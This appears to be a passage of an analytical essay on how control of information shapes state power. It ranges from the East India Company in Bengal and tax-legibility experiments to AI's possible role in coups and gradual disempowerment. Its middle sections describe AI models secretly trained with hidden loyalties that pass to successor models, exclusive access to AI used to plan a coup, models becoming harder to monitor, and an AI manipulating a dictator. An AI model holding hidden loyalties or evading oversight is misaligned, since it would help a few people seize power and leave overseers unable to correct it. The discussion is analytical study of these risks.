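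Threats also weaken with use, because other governments see them and start to prepare. China launched its own cross-border payment system in 2015, after watching the United States shut Russian companies out of parts of its financial system. About 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. Fishman doesn't expect this system to displace the dollar, and thinks China wants it as a backup that it could expand in a crisis. In the model, building this system early gives China a shorter *S*.

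Farrell and Newman note that the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected asymmetries in networks in general to shrink over time, with most dependence running both ways. Farrell and Newman reply that networks have become more centralised. Both views could be right over different periods, since a country can spend ten years reducing its dependence on one hub while its ministries start using another.

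### When states and firms strengthen each other

States and companies often want the same thing. When Boston Global Forum published Walt's argument, Alex Pentland of MIT called the choice between states and technology a "false dichotomy". He said that China would matter much less in the world without its technology sector and "could not govern so completely without it".

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, classify interactions between governments and AI companies by who acts and whether the other party gains or loses power. A government can fine a company or cut it off from the electricity grid, but it can also subsidise the company and give it priority for chips. A company can evade regulation or threaten to move abroad, but it can also supply surveillance systems and make public services more efficient. The same company may do several of these at once. The classification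 doesn't predict which interactions will happen, but it shows why a list of fights between governments and companies is a biased sample of their dealings.

Taggart and Schindler, in their essay for Atal and colleagues, think that rivalry between the United States and China has pulled technology companies back towards their home states. Intel accepted American subsidies to build factories at home. Apple tried to stay neutral and moved some of its production from China to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration still reprimanded it for not moving production to the United States. Another contributor, Alina Utrata, instead sees companies as having power over states, because a company no longer has to persuade officials if it can switch off a computer system they depend on.

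When a company partners with its home state, other governments are in a weaker position. Bremmer says that foreign governments are increasingly reluctant to crack down on American technology companies because Washington might retaliate. In the model, that lowers *q* for every other government that depends on these companies. *Digital Disintegration* describes states responding by forming "techno-blocs", groups of governments and firms that share control of key AI inputs and exclude outsiders. A small country inside such a bloc may get reliable access, but it will have to stay on good terms with the bloc's leading members.

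### The East India Company in Bengal

A private company has taken over a state's functions before. The army of the East India Company, an English trading company, defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies at Buxar in 1764. The next year the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Singh and Reuel mention that by the nineteenth century it had an army, taxes and a governing structure.

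The Company had the right to the money but did not know who owed what. That information was in the accounts of local landholders, called *zamindars*, and hereditary record-keepers, called *qanungos*, who had good reason to keep it from a new ruler. The Company at first left collection to an Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, and did not take it over directly until 1772. In 1776 its governor, Warren Hastings, was still sending out a commission to find out what the districts could pay.

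The Company still collected its revenue. Hastings believed that the famine of 1769–70 had killed a third of the population, yet he told the Company's directors that collections in 1771 had been higher than before the famine because officials had kept them up by violence. Force could replace information for a while, but the people who paid suffered terribly. In 1793 the Company fixed the landholders' payments permanently, so it no longer had to find out what each estate produced every year, but it also gave up any claim to a share of future growth. Control of the records did not protect the landholders, many of whom lost their estates because they could not meet the fixed demand.

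C. A. Bayly's *Empire and Information* (1996) finds the same dependence in the Company's political intelligence. The British expanded across India partly by taking over the networks of runners, news-writers and spies that Indian rulers had used, and they were prone to panic when those networks failed. The people in them could mislead the Company or withhold information from it, but they could not easily expel it because it had the army.

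The Company's position against the British state was much weaker. It ran short of money in 1772, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million and imposed new controls. Further laws put its political decisions under government supervision in 1784 and ended its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833. This fits Walt's view, although the process took most of a century. The Mughal emperor, who had no army that could stop the Company, never recovered the revenue of Bengal.

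Unlike the East India Company, modern technology companies do not keep armies and need a state to turn their property into territory, as Atal and colleagues point out. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies form local governments with their own taxes and courts if they bought enough land and invested $1 billion. He backed down after a public outcry. The East India Company would have been harder to refuse, but even it lost its government to the Crown in 1858. The Crown kept most of the Company's administration, including the Indian clerks who knew how to read the accounts.

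## The view that AI turns control of information into concentrated power, and its critics

The Crown needed those clerks, as well as soldiers and tax collectors, and any of them could have refused to serve it. Several writers on AI think such dependence has always limited rulers, and that AI could end it. A ruler with good enough software might read the accounts, collect the taxes and guard the palace with very few people. Some fear that a small group will deliberately seize power. Others expect power to concentrate slowly without anyone planning it. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that AI will make dictatorships work better than democracies.

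### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a would-be dictator would need far fewer accomplices if AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials. Without such systems, a plotter has to find soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will keep the government running afterwards, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn someone.

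Replacing officials with AI could make a leader much more likely to get the compliance he needs. Suppose a president who wants to cancel an election needs 50 officials to comply, and each is 95% likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five comply is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Real officials watch each other, and many will join a coup they expect to succeed. All 50 may therefore comply together, so they are a weaker safeguard than the calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that the AI always obeys. If one model does all 45 jobs and its developer has trained it to refuse unlawful orders, it will refuse the president's unlawful orders in all 45 jobs at once.

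Much depends on whom the AI serves. Davidson and his co-authors worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, as when a head of state insists that military AI follow his orders whether or not they are legal. They also worry about hidden loyalties. Someone training a model could secretly make it loyal to them while it appeared to serve the law, and it might behave normally until the army and the ministries relied on it. Since AI systems help to build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Exclusive access is a further danger. The head of an AI company might use a system that nobody else had to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons, while courts and legislators had only older ones.

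In this argument, control of the AI models and of information about them matters most. Outsiders can't easily tell what a developer has trained a model to do, and a plotter who controls the records of its use can hide the plot. Owning a large database would add little unless the plotter also had an AI that could act on it. For the plot to succeed, AI must also be able to do the work of officials and soldiers without them, the state must have given it that work, and no rival can have a system good enough to stop the plotter.

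Hidden loyalties may also be getting harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so inspectors have less reasoning to examine.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service, and that this dependence may matter more than elections. A government that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

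AI could weaken each of these ties. As AI does more work, the government collects more tax from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less reason to educate people or keep them content. Surveillance and autonomous weapons let it keep order with fewer police and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI drafts and interprets more laws, citizens become unable to follow the law without its help. Elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI for guidance on what to pass and even on what the law is.

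Governments have reasons to take each of these steps. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind one that doesn't. AI officials would also be cheaper than human ones and, if the government could control them, would not take bribes or build up power of their own.

In this account, people first lose much of their bargaining power for economic reasons, and the government's control of information then mainly keeps them from regaining it. Better surveillance helps a government stop protests before they grow, and complicated automated decisions are hard for citizens to challenge.

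Kulveit and colleagues give the example of oil states, whose governments can live on oil money instead of their citizens' taxes and use it to buy the loyalty of the army and leading families. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich and spend generously on their citizens but give them little say in who governs. That combination illustrates the argument better than poverty would.

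Researchers disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a state that already answers to voters may keep doing so when it needs their taxes less. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its government still needs Norwegians to work and staff its army.

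Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters used the state to protect themselves from these changes, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, they would become more dependent on the state just as it was becoming less dependent on them. A pensioner whose money came from AI profits might receive the same amount every week, but neither she nor her working neighbours would be paying for it, so the government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that influence between institutions can do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes.

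The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, whereas earlier technologies mostly made people more productive or took over narrow tasks. It also depends on people failing to act while their votes still count. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing work to AI does not by itself make the loss of control permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a parliament that lets AI draft its bills could hire lawyers again if it noticed the problem and lawyers were still available.

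### Why central control might stop being a handicap

Harari's argument relies on information more than those of the other writers. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) argues that democracies did better than dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships sent everything to the centre, where nobody could process it fast enough. He thinks this is one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

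AI can process far more information in one place and tends to learn better from more data. Harari argues that a government that ignored privacy and pooled its records on a billion people would get much better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. He writes that dictatorships' habit of gathering everything at the centre, once their main weakness, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

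AI would also make surveillance easier. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari says that Romania's communist secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still could not follow everyone all the time. He says a future dictator could use cameras, phones and AI to follow everyone without those agents and informers.

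This argument holds only if the extra data is accurate and AI can turn it into better decisions. That is plausible for medical research, where more patient records make patterns easier to find. It is less clear for running an economy, since much of what Soviet planners lacked was the unwritten practical knowledge that Scott calls *mētis*. People also have good reason to send false reports to a ruler who punishes bad news, and some rulers have been misled by their own information systems.

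One of Harari's own examples shows that surveillance can find someone very quickly but act on wrong information. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer in the West Bank posted a picture of himself on Facebook beside a bulldozer, with the words "good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated this as "hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him once they realised the mistake.

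AI might make a dictatorship more efficient but also easier to capture, because the ruler must also stay in control of the AI. Harari has come to doubt that this would be easy. He points out that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers had more to fear from their own subordinates than from democratic revolutions. An AI that supplied a dictator's information would only have to manipulate one suspicious man, whereas in the United States it would also have to get past Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. The paper *The Chancellor Trap* is about this kind of gatekeeping by software.

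### Slow adoption and the limits of capability

The best-known critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) writes that they place AI "in the lineage of electricity, the car, and the internet". They expect AI to change the world profoundly, but over decades.

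A new AI method affects society only after someone has turned it into a product, people have learned to use the product, and organisations and laws have adapted to it. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of legal research. A company can build a better language model and then a better research tool, but it still has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Some institutions change extremely slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

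They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable model that can only read letters to the pensions office can't stop a pension unless someone connects it to the payment system and authorises it to act. Many of the limits on AI therefore come from permissions, laws and organisations, and an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

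Narayanan and Kapoor's essay lists concentrated power among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, along with mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments. But they oppose plans to restrict the most advanced AI to a few trusted actors. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they warn that such plans rely on a single chokepoint and could permanently expand government power over what companies may build and publish. Davidson and his co-authors should share some of that worry, because they fear exclusive access to AI.

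In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A coup plotter who uses AI to break into a ministry's computers is such an attacker and could act at once. But replacing the army with AI takes years, because somebody first has to buy the machines, test them and put them into service, and this leaves time for others to object.

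Slow adoption is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues, because they already expect a gradual process. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. The proponents also expect competition to speed adoption, because a company or army that holds back may lose to one that doesn't.

### Soldiers, courts and consent

A more basic objection is that data does not give anyone command over people. Someone with a copy of every tax and police record still cannot order a soldier to shoot or a bailiff to seize a house. A court's judgment takes effect because police, banks and officials carry it out, and because most people obey without being forced.

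In the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, the plotters included the head of the KGB, the secret police, which probably had better files on the country's politicians than anyone else. They cut the telephone lines to the holiday home where President Mikhail Gorbachev was staying. The coup still collapsed within three days, largely because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

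Kulveit and colleagues would accept most of this. They say that even basic state functions depend on willing cooperation and that soldiers can refuse orders, but they argue that AI might replace the people who refuse. A fleet of armed drones controlled by the head of the KGB might well have attacked the parliament. But before the coup, he would have had to persuade the Soviet army to buy the drones and give him control of them, and the generals had good reason to refuse.

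### What adoption looks like in late 2026

In 2025, the argument that AI adoption is slow rested partly on usage figures. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cited a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, O'Reilly reported that on a given day, less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users used reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

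Adoption has since been very fast in some kinds of work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using AI to translate about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day. Many also had a growing backlog of untested ideas, the sort of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

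The wider economy has changed much less. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs over three and a half years, a small number for a country with well over 150 million workers.

One measure of workers' share of income has moved in the direction that Kulveit and colleagues feared. They wrote that labour's share of American output had stayed near 60% for over a century. By a measure not comparable with theirs, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* predicts that 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI is only one possible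 cause of the fall, and the US government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings.

Armies may adopt AI faster than most offices do. At the start of the war on Iran in February 2026, an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision. So the system greatly increased what each officer could do while still relying on officers who could refuse.

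Exclusive access has so far been brief. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By June it had released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Even two months could be long enough for a coup, since the plotters of 1991 knew within three days that they had failed. Anthropic was also open about what it had, whereas a group that wanted to use a new model for a coup would presumably keep it secret.

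Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. This counts against the prediction, although donors may not think they are acting against their interests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Harari had feared that such technology would turn democratic politics into "an emotional puppet show", but this result suggests that covert persuasion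 is unlikely to do so.

The claim that adoption is slow is right about employment but wrong about programming. We can infer little about coups from either, because coups depend on how far AI has taken over a few parts of the state, such as the army, police and communications.

### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, people building advanced AI argued publicly about how much power to give it. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

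Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

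On paper, the executives agree that people should stay in charge. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less so for a government, because much of governing consists of tasks. Calculating one pension is a task, but a system that calculates 13 million pensions with nobody checking it has some of the power of a ministry.

### Questions of fact

The disagreement turns largely on these questions:

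- Which jobs in the army, police and civil service can AI do without a person who could refuse, and which have governments actually handed over?
- Does a leader who gathers the state's data in one place gain power over courts, legislators and local governments?
- Do rulers with more data make better decisions, or does it become easier to mislead them?
- Can outsiders detect a hidden loyalty in an AI system before a government relies on it?
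- How long can one company or agency keep an important AI capability to itself?
- Once AI has taken over a government task, how long would people need to take it back?
- Do governments listen less to their citizens when they no longer need their taxes and work?

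## How much state capacity depends on information

Control of data gives someone power over a state only if the state needs the data. Researchers have tested how much states need it by comparing countries, by closely studying the tax histories of two countries, and by running experiments that change what a tax or benefits office knows while the law stays the same. The comparisons cover most of the world, but many things other than information could explain the differences between countries. The experiments are much better evidence of cause, though each covers one tax or benefit programme in one country.

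### Measuring legibility by people's ages

*The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang 2013) measures legibility without tax figures, using the last digit of people's reported ages. People who often deal with the state need a date of birth to enrol at school, vote or draw a pension, and they usually own a document showing it. People who seldom deal with the state may have to guess, and guesses tend to end in 0 or 5. One Moroccan woman told a census-taker that she was 60, adding "70 I haven't reached".

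Suppose that among 1,000 adults, 100 have a true age ending in each digit from 0 to 9, and a quarter of each group don't know their age and give the nearest multiple of five. The digits 0 and 5 then have 200 people each, and the other eight digits have 75 each. An index devised by the actuary Robert Myers adds up how far each digit's share is from 10% and halves the total. The two gaps of 10 points and eight gaps of 2.5 points add up to 40, so the score is 20, meaning that 20% of these people gave an age with the wrong last digit. The score slightly understates how many people don't know their age, because 50 of the 250 who guessed happened to be right.

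The real calculation repeats the count from ten starting ages to correct for there being fewer people at older ages. Switzerland's 2000 census scores 0.15 and Sierra Leone's 2004 census scores 22.

In a 2017 article, Lee and Zhang applied the method to 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012. According to Knowt's *Legibility and State Capacity*, a set of study notes on the article, they compared regions within 12 countries and found that one standard deviation more legibility was associated with about 10% more income tax revenue. The comparison allowed for regional income, distance from the capital, population density and terrain. In a wider comparison of up to 111 countries, the more legible ones had fewer infant deaths and more literate adults. For Kenya, the estimate implies about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births for each additional standard deviation of legibility. Lee and Zhang describe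 the results as suggestive and do not claim that legibility caused the differences.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. In 2013 Lee and Zhang used them to measure "state presence", meaning how much contact citizens have with officials, schools and laws. By 2017 they were using them to measure what the state knows about its citizens. Both readings are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions. A region with plenty of schools and clinics will have people who know their ages, and it probably has tax offices too, so its extra revenue may have little to do with what the state knows about them.

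A good score does not guarantee order either. Rwanda's 1991 census recorded ages exceptionally well for such a poor country, even though a civil war had begun the year before.

### An index of institutions

The index from Brambor and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it counts institutions that exist to gather information. STANCE's *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019), from the Lund University research programme behind the index, gives a country 20 points for a modern census, which records each person individually. The country gets 30 instead if it can produce the census from a population register that it keeps up to date. After ten years without another census, it loses a point a year. A country that held a modern census in 1950 and none afterwards would score 15 in 1965 and nothing by 1980. A statistical yearbook earns 10 points and loses one for each year the country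 fails to publish it. The civil register, population register and statistical agency count as present or absent, and a statistical model combines all five components.

It seems right to treat information as something that goes out of date, but the index doesn't account for whether a census was accurate or whether anyone in government used it. A country would keep its 20 points for ten years even if its only copy of the census were destroyed the day after publication. Brambor and colleagues also used the index mainly to study how regime changes affected information gathering, rather than how the information helped the state.

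### Statistics and taxes in Argentina and Chile

A stronger claim is that information comes first and tax follows. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer tested this in *No taxation without informational foundation* (2023), using Lee and Zhang's age scores and tax data from 1980 onwards, usually for 40 to 60 countries in each decade. Legibility one standard deviation higher was associated with extra tax revenue worth 6.5% of GDP. After they controlled for income per head, democracy, population density and terrain, the figure fell to 3.1%. That is still a large difference, about a sixth more revenue for a country that collects 18% of GDP in tax.

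The details fit the theory less well. Personal income tax should depend on information more than almost any other tax, yet vom Hau and colleagues found no significant link between legibility and income tax revenue. They suggest that income tax is too small in most developing countries for a link to appear. They also expected information to matter less for indirect taxes, such as those on sales and imports, but the estimated link was about twice as large for these as for direct taxes.

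Their historical cases are more persuasive. In the 1830s, Chile's census reached only about half of the country's administrative units, and its land survey registered about 12,000 properties. A national statistics office formally opened in 1847. Between 1840 and 1875, revenue from internal taxes, as opposed to customs duties, grew almost fortyfold, and officials came to assess more than 43,000 properties. The link between information and taxation is clearest for urban property. A survey completed in 1874 included it for the first time, and Chile began to tax it in 1878.

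Argentina created a national statistics office in 1864 and held its first modern census in 1869. Tax revenue rose from 2% of GDP in 1864 to 5% in the early 1870s and 7% by the end of the century. Officials used the new trade figures to discuss how higher tariffs would affect imports of different goods, and used foreign market prices to set the official values on which importers paid duty.

Vom Hau and colleagues doubt that growing tax revenue led to better statistics, rather than the reverse, because the statistics cost so little. The low cost is also good evidence against the view that a state must be rich before it can count its people. Argentina's statistics office consisted of a director, three officials and a concierge, and accounted for 0.4% of the interior ministry's spending. Chile relied for decades on the Catholic Church's parish records of births and deaths, and Congress did not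 approve a civil registry until 1884.

But something else could have caused both developments. Argentina became a single country in 1861, Chile won two wars, and both were selling more to the world market. Any of these could have raised revenue and made it easier to send out census-takers. The two countries were also among Latin America's earlier successes at building a state, so their histories can't show how often a government gathered good statistics and still failed to tax. *The Great Revenue Divergence* argues that neither the demands of war nor legibility can by itself explain why some states' revenues grew so much larger than others'.

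Chile later abolished its new taxes on property, inheritance and income, because a boom in nitrate exports brought in so much money. The state presumably still had its surveys. Measuring its capacity by the direct taxes it collected would have shown a steep fall, even though the government had only stopped using an ability it had.

### Paper trails in Chile and Denmark

More than a century later, Chile's tax authority took part in one of the best tests of whether information itself makes people pay taxes. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, ran two experiments on value-added tax (VAT), which brings in about half of Chile's tax revenue. Firms pay 19% of the difference between their sales and what they spent on supplies. A bakery that buys flour for 1 million pesos wants a receipt because it cuts the bakery's tax bill by 190,000 pesos. The mill would rather hide the sale,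 but the bakery's books now contain a record of it. A customer who buys bread has no reason to ask for a receipt, so that sale leaves no such record.

In the first experiment, the tax authority sent more than 100,000 firms, chosen at random from about 445,000, letters that made them expect an audit. Their VAT payments rose sharply and at once. The increase was much smaller on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers, even within the same firm. Pomeranz infers that firms were already reporting sales to other firms fairly honestly, because an auditor can more easily catch a hidden sale if the buyer has recorded it, so the threat of an audit had less effect on those sales.

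Most of these records were in handwritten books that officials could see only during an audit. The paper trail could therefore deter evasion without the tax authority holding the data, as long as firms believed they might be audited.

The second experiment took 5,600 very small firms that officials suspected of evasion and warned half of them that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers then paid more VAT but their customers did not, as one would expect if the warned firms began asking for proper receipts. The result comes from only about 27% of the firms, because delays and a very large earthquake kept auditors from reaching the rest. The audited firms in the two groups were similar in most respects, so this probably did not distort the comparison much. Among these firms the paper trail had hardly worked until the tax authority announced the audits, and Pomeranz concludes that effective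 enforcement comes from "the interaction of information with deterrence".

The Danish experiment by Kleven and colleagues covered more than 40,000 taxpayers and found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties, such as employers and banks. Officials audited a random half of the taxpayers. The following year, the earlier audits and letters threatening new ones both raised the income that people reported themselves. Neither affected income that third parties had reported, where there was little left to correct.

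However, the experiment did not randomly assign which kinds of income employers report, and wages differ from a plumber's cash in other ways. Auditors also have more trouble finding cash, so the true gap in evasion may be even wider than the one they measured. Denmark has courts and officials who can collect what people owe, so the experiment does not show what employers' reports would achieve in a country without them.

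### Property tax in Liberia and Congo

Liberia is close to the opposite case. In 2013, 95% of its residential properties were outside the tax net, according to the World Bank (2022), and the country had no comprehensive database of who owned what. After Liberia had a digital property database, *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe, 2025) tested randomly varied tax notices to owners. Some notices included the owner's name and a photograph of the property, some set out the penalties for not paying, and some did both.

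About 2% of owners normally paid the tax. Adding the name and photograph to notices raised this to over 8%, but only when the notices also described the penalties. The change paid for itself within a year, and its effects lasted into the fourth year. In a second experiment, Okunogbe found that people who were behind on their tax paid more often if they learned that the government was more likely to collect.

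A better letter quadrupled payment without any change in the state's tax law. But roughly nine in ten owners still did not pay, even when the government had shown them a picture of their house. The government had the database in every case, so the experiment varied how much owners learned about it. The result therefore shows that people respond to being identifiable, which is only part of how a register helps a tax office.

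A state that lacks information can sometimes rely on local people who have it. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2021) studies a policy in a large Congolese city that randomly assigned neighbourhoods to property tax collection by state agents or by local chiefs. Chiefs achieved compliance 3.2 percentage points higher than state agents did, and raised 44% more revenue. If the households that paid owed similar amounts in both groups, this implies that about 7% paid state agents and a little over 10% paid chiefs.

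Chiefs might collect more tax than state agents because people respect or fear them. To separate this effect from that of the chiefs' knowledge, Balán and colleagues looked at other neighbourhoods where state agents consulted the chief before collecting. The results suggest that local information about which households were likely to pay mattered most. However, the chiefs also collected more bribes.

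### Biometric payments in India

Information can also help a government spend money as intended. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2016) studies fingerprint-linked "smartcards" that the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used to pay pensions and wages from a public works programme. The state introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, so the researchers could compare subdistricts that had the cards with those still waiting for them.

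Payments from the works programme became faster and more predictable, and the money lost between the treasury and the workers fell by about 40%, even though the rollout was incomplete. The time workers saved was worth as much as the whole scheme cost. On average, people did not lose access to the programme. Loss of access had been a serious worry because a poor labourer whose fingerprint doesn't scan may go unpaid.

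When the cards were introduced, local agents working for banks also took over handing out the money, often closer to where people lived. This probably explains part of the gain in speed. The switch to local agents is a less obvious explanation for the fall in missing money, because a fingerprint check itself makes it harder to collect wages in the name of someone who never worked.

### Napoleon's land survey

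The French land survey is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that information makes states powerful. Revolutionary France decided in 1791 to tax land in proportion to the income it produced, but officials did not know how much that was. An official report of 1817 put the average rate at 16.6% in the department of Cantal and 10% in neighbouring Haute-Loire. Within a department, some people paid 2.4% and others 50%. To measure the income from land, Napoleon had ordered surveyors in 1807 to map and value every plot in the country.

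Surveyors had covered about a third of France when Napoleon's regime fell in 1814. The restored monarchy disliked the project, and a law of 1821 made the survey optional, left the departments to pay for it and let local landowners value the land. The law also dropped the aim of equalizing the land tax between communes, the smallest units of local government. The survey reached the last communes under this law by about 1846.

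Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, dated the surveyors' arrival in each of 2,697 cantons, which are small groups of communes. Because they arrived in different years, she could compare areas that already had a map with areas that did not. The tax data exist only for whole departments, so that part of the analysis is coarser. As surveyors mapped more of a department, its land tax revenue did not rise and, if anything, fell. The state appointed local men as tax collectors about as often as before and spent just as much on billeting soldiers with people who paid late. At the canton level, Degrave found no clear change in how often villagers attacked the gendarmes, the national police.

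The map did have other effects. Five years after a centrally run survey, a canton was 3.6% more likely to have a public works project approved. Communes also privatised more of their common land. An agreed map makes both easier, but neither gives the state much more control.

The one gain in tax took a long time to appear. In 1881, communes that central surveyors had mapped before 1821 collected about 3.5% more direct tax per person than nearby communes that landowners had helped to value. Degrave controlled for differences such as distance from administrative towns, but she can't rule out others. The journal version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), gives these local effects more weight and concludes that the survey failed as a broad fiscal reform but arguably strengthened the state's local reach.

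Revenue is an odd way to judge the survey, however, because its sponsors said their aim was fairness. The government set the total land tax and divided it among places, so a better map could show who should pay more and who less without raising the total. Landowners also wanted the total to stay low. From the 1820s on, indirect taxes grew from 20% to about 60% of ordinary revenue, so the land tax became less and less important.

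The survey still failed on fairness, at least between communes. Communes whose tax had gone up complained, and the government cancelled the increases, choosing not to act on the information it had.

According to Knowt, Lee and Zhang use Sweden's land maps, begun in 1628, to illustrate how legibility supports taxation. But Degrave quotes the mapping historians Roger Kain and Elizabeth Baigent, who found that Sweden never directly used the survey to revise its taxes. Both accounts could be right if the useful records were the tax registers of peasant households, which royal bailiffs had been compiling since about 1540.

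### Whether better data or a more capable state comes first

Capable states find it easier to collect data, so separating cause from effect requires a case where information improved for an unrelated reason. Garfias and Sellars (2024), in *Fiscal legibility and state development*, found one in colonial Mexico. In the sixteenth century, miners adopted the patio process, which used mercury to refine silver. The Spanish Crown controlled the supply of mercury, so officials could estimate a district's silver production from its mercury purchases.

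Garfias and Sellars report that after this, mining districts moved to direct rule by the Crown's own agents more than other districts did. Over the long term, the Crown also invested more in gathering information there. They argue that a ruler who can't observe what a district produces has to leave it to powerful local people and let them keep much of the revenue. Better information lets the ruler check on his own agents, which makes it worthwhile to send them. Once they are there, it is also worth paying for a census or a tax office.

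This means causation runs in a loop, whereas vom Hau and colleagues think it runs mainly from information to tax. The loop seems more convincing because it would help explain why, as they observe, countries with good information and high taxes tend to keep their lead for decades. The Mexican evidence has a weakness, since the new process also made silver mining more profitable, and the Crown had good reason to send its own men wherever there was more silver.

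The loop also depends on a ruler who acts on the first improvement. The Spanish Crown did, and mine owners could not easily hide how much mercury they had bought from the Crown. In France after 1821, however, landowners helped decide what was recorded about their own land.

The modern experiments avoid the problem of which way causation runs, because the state stays the same while the information changes. They show that better data can make a government better at a particular task, but they don't measure how much of the difference between Denmark and Liberia comes from data. Liberia's most effective tax notice persuaded about one property owner in twelve to pay, so the country would need much more than a register to collect tax as Denmark does.

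### What else a state needs

One requirement is the ability to punish. The Liberian notices worked only with penalties, and the Chilean paper trail worked only with the prospect of an audit. This counts against the strongest version of the view that information is the foundation of state power. It does fit the tax model that goes with that view, in which evasion is profitable if the state can't collect the fine.

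A government also needs staff who can act on what they learn. Phillips, in *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, compared different official records of the same schools to see how accurately a government knew its own assets, and asked what happens when a school or clinic becomes more legible. The preliminary answer was "not much". This is only a brief summary of early work, but the finding makes sense, because a ministry may learn from an accurate database that a clinic has no nurse and still have to find one, pay her and persuade her to stay.

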